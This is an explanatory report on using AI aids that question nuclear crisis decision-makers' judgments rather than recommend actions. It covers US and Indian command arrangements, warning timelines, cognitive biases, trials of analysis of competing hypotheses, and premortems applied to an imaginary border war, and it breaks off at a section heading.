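# Nuclear crisis aids that challenge leaders instead of recommending actions

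## How nuclear crisis decisions are made and where an aid could challenge them

In a nuclear crisis, a few people, and in the United States ultimately one person, must judge what an adversary is doing and choose a response. Most proposals for using artificial intelligence (AI) in these decisions involve a recommendation engine, which names or ranks the actions a decision-maker should take. A challenge aid instead questions a judgment or a plan and leaves the choice of action to the person. It might offer other explanations for the adversary's behaviour or show what nobody has checked. Whether it could help depends on who makes the decision and how long they have.

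### Who decides

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and no one else has to approve the decision. Specialists call this sole authority. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces it largely to policy tradition. The National Security Council first codified it in 1948, in a paper that left the decision to "the Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required". The Congressional Research Service instead treats the power as inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief.

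If the warning system detected an attack or something unusual, the president would join an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's most senior officer) and other military leaders. They would give their assessment and explain the options, most of which planners drew up long before. A military aide who is always near the president carries a satchel, the "football", which reportedly holds a book of war plans. The president can pick one or, if there is time, ask Strategic Command, which commands the nuclear forces, for an alternative. Neither the generals nor Congress can overrule the president's order. General Mark Milley, then chairman, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command. His role was to authenticate the order and make sure the president was fully informed.

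Officers only have to obey legal orders, so they have some room to object. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Those doubts concern the laws of war, such as whether a strike is proportionate, but a legal order can still rest on a misreading of the adversary. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, has described the system as "designed for speed and decisiveness. It's not designed to debate the decision."

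In India, the decision belongs to a group. *Nuclear command and control*, an encyclopedia article, lists the Nuclear Command Authority as responsible for operational decisions about the country's nuclear weapons. India's cabinet announced the authority's make-up in January 2003. Only its Political Council, led by the prime minister, can authorise nuclear use. Its Executive Council, led by the national security adviser, supplies information for the decision and carries it out. The same announcement limited nuclear use to retaliation. On paper, an Indian challenge aid would serve a council that has to reach a decision together, while an American one would serve a president who may ignore everyone in the conference. It is unclear how far an Indian prime minister would defer to colleagues in a crisis.

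### The warning clock and the crisis clock

Missiles launched from Russian territory would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that. A president who wanted to retaliate before the warheads damaged American weapons or the command system would have to fit everything from detection to launch into that time. Mechanical and administrative steps would use up some of it, and the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the report of the attack, review the options and choose, according to estimates cited by the Congressional Research Service.

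The ten-minute limit applies only to launching before the incoming warheads land. Bombers can leave their bases early and submarines would probably survive, so the president could also wait. Analysts disagree about how free the president would really be to do so. Some argue that Cold War planners built the command system around prompt launch. They also argue that the time pressure could start a war by accident, since the United States received several false warnings in those years. Others answer that no president would mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack.

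The warning system already contains one check. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the American assessment of an attack draws on two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites, so a fault in one should not show up in the other. This helps against a broken sensor, but it doesn't stop a leader from mistaking the purpose of a real launch. In January 1995, Russia correctly detected a Norwegian research rocket, but the launch still set off an alert that reportedly reached President Boris Yeltsin.

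The crisis clock runs much more slowly. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate outside the launch-on-warning case. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasted thirteen days. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for several days, and Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) counts the fighting, which included Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan, as a rare conventional conflict between nuclear powers. An American decision to use nuclear weapons first would also fall on the crisis clock, because no incoming missile would set a deadline.

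The judgments a president forms over days of a crisis affect the decision made in its last minutes. A president who has spent a week concluding that the adversary means to attack will read an unclear radar track differently from one who has spent the week doubting it. So an aid that challenges the president's thinking on the third day may improve that final decision more than anything it could show on a screen in the last ten minutes.

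### Four errors a challenge might catch

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and believe evidence that fits what one already thinks. In the early 1980s, the KGB ordered its officers abroad to report signs that NATO was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, colleagues who did not believe an attack was coming reported such signs anyway.

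Overconfidence means being more certain than the evidence warrants. In September 1962, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to base nuclear missiles in Cuba, although the first missiles had already arrived.

In groupthink, a term the psychologist Irving Janis popularized in the 1970s, a close group drifts towards agreement because its members keep their doubts to themselves. Five advisers might each suspect that an attack warning is false but stay quiet because the other four seem convinced.

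Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Shanahan expects it to be worst under the time pressure, ambiguity and stress of a crisis. In September 1983, Soviet warning satellites registered five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false, but an officer less sceptical of the computer might have reported an attack.

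Automation bias is an especially awkward problem for anyone designing a challenge aid, because a leader can accept a computer's objections as uncritically as its advice.

### One report on two screens

In an imaginary border war, satellite pictures on the fourth day show a dozen mobile missile launchers leaving their bases at night. The launchers can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and the president's advisers are inclined to think the adversary is about to fire.

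A recommendation engine might display "launch preparation: 70 per cent likely" above a ranked list of options, which could be to hit the launchers on the road with conventional missiles, put American forces on higher alert, or keep watching. The president can take the first option or move down the list. Former officials do discuss tools of roughly this sort. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, said in ChinaTalk's podcast interview *Nukes and AI* that AI could "recommend options", for instance by identifying targets that matter less to the political objective or that other weapons have already destroyed. Vaddi's reason was that people could hardly keep track of a nuclear war in real time while a president was deciding minute by minute.

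A challenge aid would start from the same pictures, along with the advisers' current beliefs and the actions they favor. It could do four jobs.

| Job | What the aid does | What it might display about the launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Generate rival hypotheses | Gives other explanations that fit the same facts | The adversary fears an attack and is scattering its launchers to save them. Or this is an exercise. Or it is a show of resolve, meant for the satellites. |
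| Run a premortem | Has the planners assume that their plan has failed and explain why | It is next week and the strike has gone badly. Four launchers escaped, and the adversary took the strike as the start of an attempt to disarm it. What did we miss? |
| Argue against the favoured option | Sets out the best case against it | A frightened opponent would move its launchers too. A strike now ends any chance of finding out which it is. |
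| Surface missing information | Lists what nobody has checked | There are no pictures of the warhead store since noon. Nobody has compared the dates of last year's exercises. Nobody has used the hotline. |

The recommendation engine's "70 per cent" doesn't show that the departure of the launchers is weak evidence. An adversary would move them if it were preparing to fire or if it feared being hit, so the movement alone does little to separate the two explanations. Warheads leaving the store would be diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence that is more likely under one hypothesis than another. The rest of the judgement is political. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, makes a similar point, that AI may be good at detecting a missile launch, but deciding whether it is a real threat takes an understanding of the political and military context that the system may lack. A challenge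 aid may lack that understanding too, but its output is mostly questions, which the people in the room may be able to answer.

A challenge aid that lists five objections to a strike and none to waiting has in effect recommended waiting. To avoid making recommendations, it has to challenge whichever option leaders favour, including the cautious one.

### Where the aid could sit

The earliest place for an aid is with intelligence analysts, before a crisis or in its first days. They write the assessments that a leader will later hear in summary, and they have time to investigate the aid's suggestions and discard the bad ones. The drawback is that their assessments pass through other people before reaching the president, so an analyst may note three explanations for the launchers and the president may hear only one.

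Advisers could use an aid during a crisis, before or between meetings, which suits the limited time available. A national security adviser who finds an objection convincing can raise it in person and defend it when the president pushes back, which works much better than showing the president the objection on a screen. But the adviser can also keep the objection from reaching the president.

The third place is in front of the leader. No one can filter the challenge there, but after a missile warning the leader would have to read it within those ten minutes, during the conference and perhaps without ever having used the tool. There might be time for one line, such as a note that only one type of sensor has detected the missiles. Anything longer would have to come earlier, in rehearsals or in the preceding days. Shanahan warns that during a crisis nobody may have time to ask how AI affected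 the intelligence behind a recommendation, and wants leaders to know what part it played. They should know the same about challenge aids. If an analyst dropped a hypothesis because a program produced a good case against it, the president should be able to find that out.

### What governments have promised and what they are building

Official statements about AI and nuclear weapons deal almost entirely with who makes the decision. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France adopted versions of the pledge that year, though Shanahan notes that the paper the three governments submitted to the United Nations did not mention AI. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise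 nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's order.

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi, who was in government at the time, would not call this an agreement and described it only as the same sentence in two accounts of a meeting. Two years later it was still unclear whether either country had acted on it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That covers far more than nuclear weapons, which Bessent did not specifically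 mention. Perry World House observes that governments find it fairly easy to disavow a machine that launches on its own but have made no formal commitments to renounce one. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise treats human launch authority as a broad political principle that still needs operational safeguards.

None of these pledges distinguishes between a recommendation engine and a challenge aid. A president who accepts the top item on a ranked list after ninety seconds would still count as a human in the loop. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) raises the same question of what meaningful human control amounts to when leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or when AI has shortened the time to decide so much that they have to.

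The public record on actual systems in 2026 mostly concerns speed and data handling. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) said that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" among the Pentagon's priorities to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, although work continued on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. American forces had already used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in the war with Iran. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for software that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence data and finds connections that analysts might miss. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes AI entering systems that predict an adversary's missile launches and identify what to disable beforehand, an approach that officers call "left of launch".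 In the imaginary border war, such a system would watch the launchers and help pick the targets. General Anthony Cotton, while head of Strategic Command, said it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making".

Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative described AI as already moving into decision support and targeting across the wider nuclear enterprise. AI used in these ways can influence a leader even if it is not part of the formal procedures.

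No nuclear leader is publicly known to use a challenge aid, though a classified one could exist, because governments disclose little about nuclear command. The European Leadership Network, a London think tank, has tried bias warnings in a simulated nuclear crisis. But most of the evidence on whether such challenges improve judgment comes from outside the nuclear field, much of it from intelligence analysts, who have for decades used written methods to question their own conclusions.

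## Analysis of competing hypotheses and its trials with analysts

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is one of the best-known structured analytic techniques, which are fixed written procedures meant to expose an intelligence analyst's assumptions and counter bias. The analyst draws up a matrix that compares each piece of evidence with several explanations, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. In principle, ACH is a challenge aid, because it presents rival explanations to someone who already has a favourite and leaves the choice to that person. American and British agencies have taught it for years, but in the few experiments so far it has mostly failed to make analysts more accurate.

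### Where the method came from

Richards Heuer spent 24 years as a CIA operations officer before moving to the agency's analytic side in 1975. According to the CIA's obituary, *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) grew out of an argument over Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who had defected to the United States. Nosenko's case officer thought the KGB had sent Nosenko to mislead the CIA, and wrote a thousand-page case for this view. Heuer found it persuasive, but then found a rebuttal by Bruce Solie of the CIA's Office of Security even more persuasive. He decided that both men, like lawyers, had picked the evidence that suited their side.

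In the mid-1980s Heuer helped start a CIA course on detecting deception, and ACH became a regular part of it. James Bruce, who ran the course with Heuer, recalls that an early graduate used the method to expose a Libyan trick. Libya had convinced American analysts that an accidental fire had knocked out its chemical weapons plant at Rabta. This is a single success recalled by a colleague, so it is weak evidence of how often the method works.

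The method reached a wider public through Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles written for the CIA between 1978 and 1986. The attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons made agencies keen on techniques that promised to reduce bias. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a dissertation on twelve of these techniques, describes the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 as requiring analysts to use them.

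### The eight steps

Heuer's target was a habit that decision analysts call satisficing. An analyst picks the explanation that seems most likely, checks that the evidence fits it, and stops. The same evidence may fit other explanations equally well, but the analyst never looks. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps for avoiding this:

1. List the possible hypotheses, with help from colleagues who see the problem differently. A hypothesis stays on the list until there is evidence against it, even if there is none for it.
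2. List the evidence, including assumptions and anything that ought to have happened but hasn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses where necessary, and delete evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
5. Go down each column and try to disprove the hypothesis. The one with the fewest marks against it is probably the most likely.
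6. Ask what would happen to the conclusion if the few items that decide it were wrong, or if the adversary had planted them.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the unlikely ones.
8. Name in advance the future events that would change the conclusion.

Heuer thought the third step was the most important because it shows analysts which evidence is diagnostic and which would fit several hypotheses. A doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but learns little about which illness it is. Analysts who fill in the matrix often discover that most of the evidence for their favourite explanation also fits others.

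The fifth step counts only the evidence against a hypothesis, because almost any reasonable explanation has a long list of facts that fit it, and many of those facts fit its rivals too. A single fact that clearly conflicts with an explanation may be enough to reject it. Heuer took this principle from science and also meant it to correct people's natural tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what they believe. The count gives only a rough ranking, and Heuer insisted that the analyst make the decision rather than take it from the matrix.

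David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami, who have tested ACH, think Heuer misapplied the scientific principle. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but hardly any single report could disprove the claim that a country is building a nuclear weapon. A report against that claim usually just makes it less likely, and other reports can make it more likely again. If analysts count only the evidence against each explanation, one with four strong reports for it and one strong report against it ranks below a rival with almost no support and one weak report against it.

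Heuer illustrated the first step with India's 1998 nuclear tests, which took place after American intelligence agencies had reported no indication that India would test soon. He argued that an analyst using ACH would certainly have listed the possibility that India was planning a test and hiding the preparations. The analyst would then have asked whether American intelligence could have detected hidden preparations. Heuer wanted analysts to ask a similar question whenever they were tempted to write "there is no evidence that". He was arguing in hindsight, and analysts who didn't think of concealment in 1998 might not have thought of it using ACH either. But the question takes only seconds to ask, and an adviser could put it to a president.

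### The border war in a matrix

In the imaginary border war, the adversary's mobile launchers have left their bases. Three more reports then come in: the adversary's leaders have entered bunkers, an intermediary has passed on a quiet offer of talks, and the adversary has not called up its reserves. The advisers consider three hypotheses: the adversary is preparing a first strike (H1), protecting its forces out of fear (H2), or holding an exercise or sending a signal (H3).

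The numbers in the table are invented. The priors are the probabilities the advisers assigned before any reports arrived. Each likelihood is the chance of seeing a given report if the hypothesis were true.

| | H1: first strike | H2: fear | H3: exercise or signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Launchers disperse | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Leaders enter bunkers | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Quiet offer of talks | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
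| No reserves called up | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Prior × likelihoods | 0.0043 | 0.0972 | 0.0292 |
| Probability by Bayes' rule | 3% | 74% | 22% |
| Marks against (0.3 or less) | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. For each hypothesis, the advisers multiply the prior by the four likelihoods. For H1 that is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3, or about 0.0043. They then divide each product by the sum of all three, about 0.131, so that the probabilities add up to one. Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the reports are independent once the hypothesis is fixed.

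The dispersal of the launchers started the alarm, but it is equally likely under all three hypotheses, so the advisers could delete its row and get the same answer. Whether leaders have entered the bunkers matters much more, because they are four times as likely to do so before a first strike as during an exercise.

To mimic ACH, the last row counts any likelihood of 0.3 or less as inconsistent with the hypothesis. The count ranks the hypotheses in the same order as Bayes' rule, with fear first, then an exercise, then a first strike. But the marks don't show whether a first strike has a 3 or a 20 per cent chance, which a president would want to know. They also depend on the threshold the advisers choose. If it were 0.25, H1 would lose a mark and tie with H3, though H3 is nearly seven times as likely.

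The count also leaves out the priors. A more suspicious group of advisers might have started with 0.5 for a first strike, 0.3 for fear and 0.2 for an exercise. The marks would still be two, none and one, but the same four reports would leave the advisers with a 24 per cent chance of a first strike, slightly more than the 22 per cent for an exercise.

Now suppose the bunker report arrives in three versions: an intercepted message, a cable from an allied embassy and a newspaper story, all from the same official. The analyst gives each version its own row, so H3 now has three marks against it, while H1 still has two. That moves H1, a first strike, above H3 into second place. The repetition adds no information, so the correct probabilities are still 3, 74 and 22 per cent.

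If the advisers make the same mistake with Bayes' rule and multiply by the bunker likelihoods three times, they again get the wrong order, with a first strike at 7 per cent and an exercise at 3 per cent. With either method, someone has to ask where the reports came from. Heuer's sixth step includes checking the sources of the key evidence, but analysts fill in the matrix one row at a time, and it has no place to record that three rows repeat the same evidence.

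The sixth step is more useful for catching a wrong likelihood. An adversary planning a surprise attack might leave its reserves at home. If advisers who consider this raise the likelihood of seeing no call-up before a first strike from 0.3 to 0.8, the estimated chance of a first strike rises from 3 to about 8 per cent, without any new reports.

### Early trials

Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, published the first controlled test of the method in 2000, using analysts from American military intelligence centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reported that the method had offered a significant advantage over less formal approaches. That overstated his result, because the method had helped the analysts with one of two problems and made little difference to the other.

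Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, studied the bias that Heuer wanted to reduce. The same four researchers had already described the experiment in a technical report with the same title (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004). They recruited 24 employees of a large research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, and asked them to explain the explosion that wrecked a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. A crewman might have rammed the gunpowder in too hard, static electricity might have set it off, or the gun captain might have planted a device. Nobody has ever settled the question, so all three explanations were still possible.

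Participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds. After each round, they divided 100 points among the explanations to show how confident they were in each. Twelve used ACH and rated each item as they read it. The other twelve read the evidence without a matrix and rated the items only at the end. The researchers then checked whether people who already believed an explanation gave higher ratings to the next round's evidence for it.

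The correlation between belief and later ratings was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. People seldom misread contrary evidence as favourable, but they gave it less weight.

Among participants with no intelligence experience, though, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among the former analysts it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could again be due to chance. One explanation is that the former analysts showed less bias to begin with, so ACH had less to correct. ACH might therefore help a president more than it helped them, since presidents have usually never worked as analysts. But the result for inexperienced people comes from seven participants with ACH and five without, far too few to rely on.

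Other early trials were about as small. In 2008, Convertino and colleagues gave a shared version of ACH to nine groups of three students. They found confirmation bias in every group, and more of it in groups whose members started out agreeing. That result is worrying for like-minded advisers, although the experiment had no comparison groups working without ACH.

### Fifty British analysts

The most informative trial took place at a British intelligence organisation, where 50 analysts were about to take a course that included ACH. They had worked as analysts for 14 months on average. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to take the half-day of ACH training before the experiment and the rest to take it afterwards. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) reported the probabilities the analysts gave. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence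 analysis*, examined how the same analysts worked through the problem.

The task was a puzzle with a correct answer. The analysts had to say which of four tribes in an invented region a captured man came from. The tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the region's people. The analysts had twelve facts about the man, such as his age group and language, and knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, there was a 46 per cent chance that he came from the third tribe and a 31 per cent chance that he came from the largest.

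| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Took account of how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested the conclusion against changed assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The training changed how analysts worked. Those trained in ACH paid more attention to diagnostic evidence and tested their conclusions much more often. They were also far more likely to ignore the sizes of the tribes. These sizes are the priors in this puzzle, and the ACH matrix leaves them out. The trained analysts chose the right tribe about as often as the others.

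Most of the analysts trained in ACH didn't follow the method exactly. Only five of the 25 counted just the evidence against each tribe, as their trainers had taught them, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. Dhami and colleagues point out that counting both sides loses less information than Heuer's rule. But it means the trial tested ACH as analysts really use it, which is probably not how Heuer intended.

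Analysts in both groups estimated the probabilities poorly. Each analyst's figures for the four tribes should have added up to 100 per cent, but the totals averaged 177 per cent with ACH and 154 per cent without it. The average error was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without. This difference was not statistically significant, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 11 points worse with ACH to 2 points better. The accuracy figures are therefore not enough to support Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami's conclusion that ACH can make assessments worse. Any benefit to accuracy on this task was probably small.

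The analysts who used ACH were much better at judging how useful each of the twelve facts was. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami compared the analysts' ratings with a mathematical measure of usefulness, and the average correlation was 0.68 with ACH and 0.17 without it. But the ACH users who rated the facts best were no more accurate about the tribe, because they lost the benefit of spotting good evidence when they combined it.

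Simple arithmetic did more for accuracy than the training. Adjusting each analyst's four probability estimates to add up to 100 per cent cut the average error by 35 per cent and removed nearly all of the difference between the groups. Averaging the adjusted estimates of all fifty analysts brought the total reduction to 61 per cent, and averaging groups of three was enough to get most of that further gain. Averaging reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount, so much of the gain came from smoothing out extreme numbers. However, averaging improved the ranking of the tribes only when the answers came from real analysts.

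The trial was a hard test for ACH for two reasons. The puzzle named all four tribes, and 48 of the 50 analysts listed them all, so the method had no chance to bring up an explanation that people had missed. The researchers also told the comparison group to consider how likely all the hypotheses were, to say which evidence was most diagnostic, and to explain why they had rejected the alternatives. Fourteen of those 25 analysts drew a matrix much like Heuer's without any training. The trial therefore compared the full method with a three-sentence version of it, and the short version did just as well. That is rather encouraging for a crisis, when nobody has half a day to spare, but it doesn't show that the short version works, because no group worked without either version.

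Dhami and colleagues argue that if ACH doesn't help with a tidy puzzle, there is no reason to expect it to help with real intelligence, which is incomplete and sometimes deliberately false. This argument is fair about combining evidence but less convincing about finding hypotheses, because the puzzle supplied them.

### Later trials

In 2019, Martha Whitesmith used an intelligence scenario to test whether ACH reduces confirmation bias and serial position effects, in which the order of the evidence changes the conclusion. It reduced neither, according to Karvetski and Mandel's *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020). Order matters in a crisis because the first alarming report may affect how leaders interpret everything that follows. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter of Whitesmith's book, pools earlier experiments and finds no compelling evidence that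 these biases work differently in intelligence than elsewhere. If so, results from analysts may also be relevant to advisers.

Karvetski and Mandel addressed another complaint about the earlier tests, which had used numerical evidence that participants could assume was perfectly accurate. They varied the reliability of the sources and the credibility of the information, as would happen in a real crisis. The probabilities given by people who used ACH were still no more coherent than those given by people who used no technique.

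Mandel took part in both the British trial and the 2020 experiment, and is a prominent critic of the techniques. But Whitesmith reached a similar result separately, which makes the finding more credible. Nobody has shown that ACH reliably improves accuracy.

### The wider dispute

In 2018 Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, Mandel and Philip Tetlock made two criticisms of structured techniques in general. The first is that biases come in opposing pairs. A technique that reduces overconfidence can leave people underconfident, and agencies have no way to measure when they have gone too far. ACH carries this risk. Heuer noted that people who use it often become less sure of what they thought they knew, and he assumed that this was usually an improvement. But Mandel and Alan Barnes had found in 2014 that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were already underconfident, and more doubt would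 make that worse. In a nuclear crisis, overcorrecting for the tendency to see attacks that aren't coming could lead people to explain away a real one.

The second criticism is that breaking a judgment into dozens of cells can add random error, even though it looks rigorous. Each cell needs a small judgment of its own, and the analyst may make it differently each time. ACH doesn't define "inconsistent" or how much worse "highly inconsistent" is. The British trial supports this criticism, since only one of the 25 analysts with ACH applied the scoring rule consistently to all the evidence, compared with four of the nine others whose scoring the researchers could check.

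Defenders reply that the techniques have purposes besides accuracy. A completed matrix records what the analyst considered, and a colleague who disagrees can point to the exact cell. Disagreements are much harder to locate in an essay that argues smoothly for one conclusion. Heuer and Randolph Pherson, his co-author on a later handbook, also argued that a technique has "face validity" if it addresses a known weakness in human thinking and appears to succeed.

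Face validity is a weak argument for ACH once there are trials. The argument that ACH makes reasoning reviewable is stronger, but it holds only if the matrix reflects how the analyst decided. Nine of the 25 British analysts who used ACH reached conclusions that did not match their own revised matrices, so a reviewer who studied those matrices would have learned little about their real reasons. But the mismatch was visible only because the analysts had written down their scores, and a good reviewer would have asked about it. Whether reviewers in practice catch more mistakes this way remains largely untested.

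### How little the agencies checked

Heuer wanted more testing of structured analytic techniques, but no part of the American intelligence community then had the authority or money to test them systematically. In a December 2009 talk, *The Evolution of Structured Analytic Techniques*, he proposed a government centre for analytic tradecraft and suggested that universities could do the first stage of testing more cheaply than the agencies.

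Little had changed by 2016, when the RAND Corporation published *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, by Artner, Girven and James Bruce. They interviewed managers, analysts and methods specialists, and found no agency that routinely measured how often analysts used the techniques or whether the work improved. Bruce had taught alongside Heuer, so this was not a hostile review.

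Artner and colleagues also read 63 intelligence products from 2013 and 2014. Eighteen showed some sign of a structured technique. Those products generally considered a wider range of outcomes, while many of the others assumed that current trends would continue. The reviewers did not check which products had proved right, and they warned that the sample was too small for general conclusions. Most of the eighteen used scenarios. None visibly used ACH, even though it had been taught for three decades, but some analysts may have filled in a matrix without mentioning it.

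In interviews, almost everyone said that many analysts found the techniques too time-consuming, especially for reports with short deadlines. Supporters answered that starting them early saves editing time later. In a 2007 study, Army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions.

### From analysts to a president

None of these trials involved a head of government or put participants under the pressure of a nuclear crisis. The battleship task took up to two hours and the British one a morning or an afternoon, so nobody will fill in a matrix in the ten minutes after a missile warning. Analysts could fill one in over the days of a crisis. A language model could do it in seconds, but if it used Heuer's scoring rule, its results would have the rule's faults.

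The analysts in the tribes puzzle also knew the size of each tribe, which gave them a prior. No president will have an equivalent figure for how often a frightened nuclear power decides to strike first. Advisers will disagree about the prior, and the matrix hides the disagreement because it leaves the prior out. A better aid would show it. In the border war, for example, it could show that the same four reports imply a 3 per cent chance of a first strike under one adviser's prior and 24 per cent under another's. The two could then discuss why one of them thought an attack more likely from the start, instead of arguing about the bunkers.

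The trials give some support for keeping the part of ACH that judges evidence and replacing the part that combines it. People who used the matrix got better at recognising diagnostic evidence, but they didn't combine it any better. So an aid might ask the advisers how likely each report would be if the adversary were only afraid, check which reports share a source, and have a computer multiply the probabilities. Nobody has tested such an aid on leaders in a crisis. It would also deal only with what the adversary is doing, and advisers who get that right can still choose a plan that fails.

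## The premortem as a test of a favoured plan

Suppose the advisers in the imaginary border war correctly conclude that the adversary has scattered its launchers out of fear. They might still favour a limited conventional strike on the launchers, because even a frightened adversary may fire them. They could test that plan with a premortem, in which they assume the strike has failed and explain why. There is fairly good evidence that premortems make people less confident in a plan, but much less evidence that they lead to better decisions.

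### Klein's procedure

The psychologist Gary Klein, in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), described the exercise for business teams that have a plan but haven't started on it. It has five steps:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the team has carried out the plan and that it has failed spectacularly.
3. Everyone separately writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally keep quiet about out of politeness or for political reasons.
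4. Each person in turn reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, until the shared list includes them all.
5. The project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

In an ordinary critique, the leader asks what might go wrong. Anyone who answers is predicting trouble for the boss's plan, and it is acceptable to say "nothing much". In a premortem, the leader asks the group to imagine that the plan has already failed and to explain why, so people can give reasons without seeming disloyal. A premortem also gives everyone the job of arguing against the plan, whereas a devil's advocate does it alone.

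*The premortem*, Collins's review of the method and its evidence, retells one of Klein's examples. A team was developing computer algorithms for people who plan air campaigns. During the premortem, a previously silent member pointed out that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut that would solve this, but had been reluctant to mention it. The team had known about both the problem and the solution, and only needed a reason to talk about them.

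### A strike that led to nuclear use

In the border war, the national security adviser gathers six people and goes through the plan, which is for American forces to hit a dozen launchers with conventional missiles in one night and then stop. The adviser tells the group that ten days have passed, the strike went ahead, and the adversary has used a nuclear weapon. They have ten minutes to write down why, without talking. The exercise takes the nuclear use as given, so nobody can object that the adversary would never do it.

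The group then pools its answers, merges the duplicates and turns each cause into something to watch for or something to change.

| What went wrong | Warning sign | Change of plan |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary thought the strike was the start of an attempt to destroy all its nuclear forces, and fired before it could lose them. | Warheads leave the store. | Avoid the warhead store and any purely nuclear units. |
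| Four launchers escaped, but the strike had cut their crews off from headquarters. The crews had orders to fire if they lost contact. | Intercepted messages give crews permission to fire on their own. | Take communications sites off the target list. |
| The message that the strike was limited reached the adversary's leaders six hours late, because they were in bunkers. | A test message gets no reply. | Set up a working line first, and don't strike without one. |
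| The strike went well, so commanders carried out another the next night. The adversary had been ready to stop after the first. | Commanders ask for more targets within hours. | Require a new order from the president for any further strike. |

These changes might make the strike safer. But if the crews might have orders to fire when they lose contact, and nobody can find out whether they do, changing the target list may not be enough. The advisers would have to ask whether to strike at all. Klein's fifth step doesn't prompt that question, because it is about strengthening the plan.

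The list also doesn't show how likely nuclear use is, because the group assumed it. Six clever people could write a similar list about a good plan. So the four causes they found are weak evidence against the strike, just as the movement of the launchers was weak evidence of an attack.

For the same reason, the advisers should also run the exercise on the option of waiting. This time the adviser would tell them that they held back and the adversary fired first. In a course outlined in ShadowBox Training's *The Power of Pre-mortems*, Klein teaches a "double-barreled" version for balancing the risks of acting against those of inaction.

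### More reasons and less confidence

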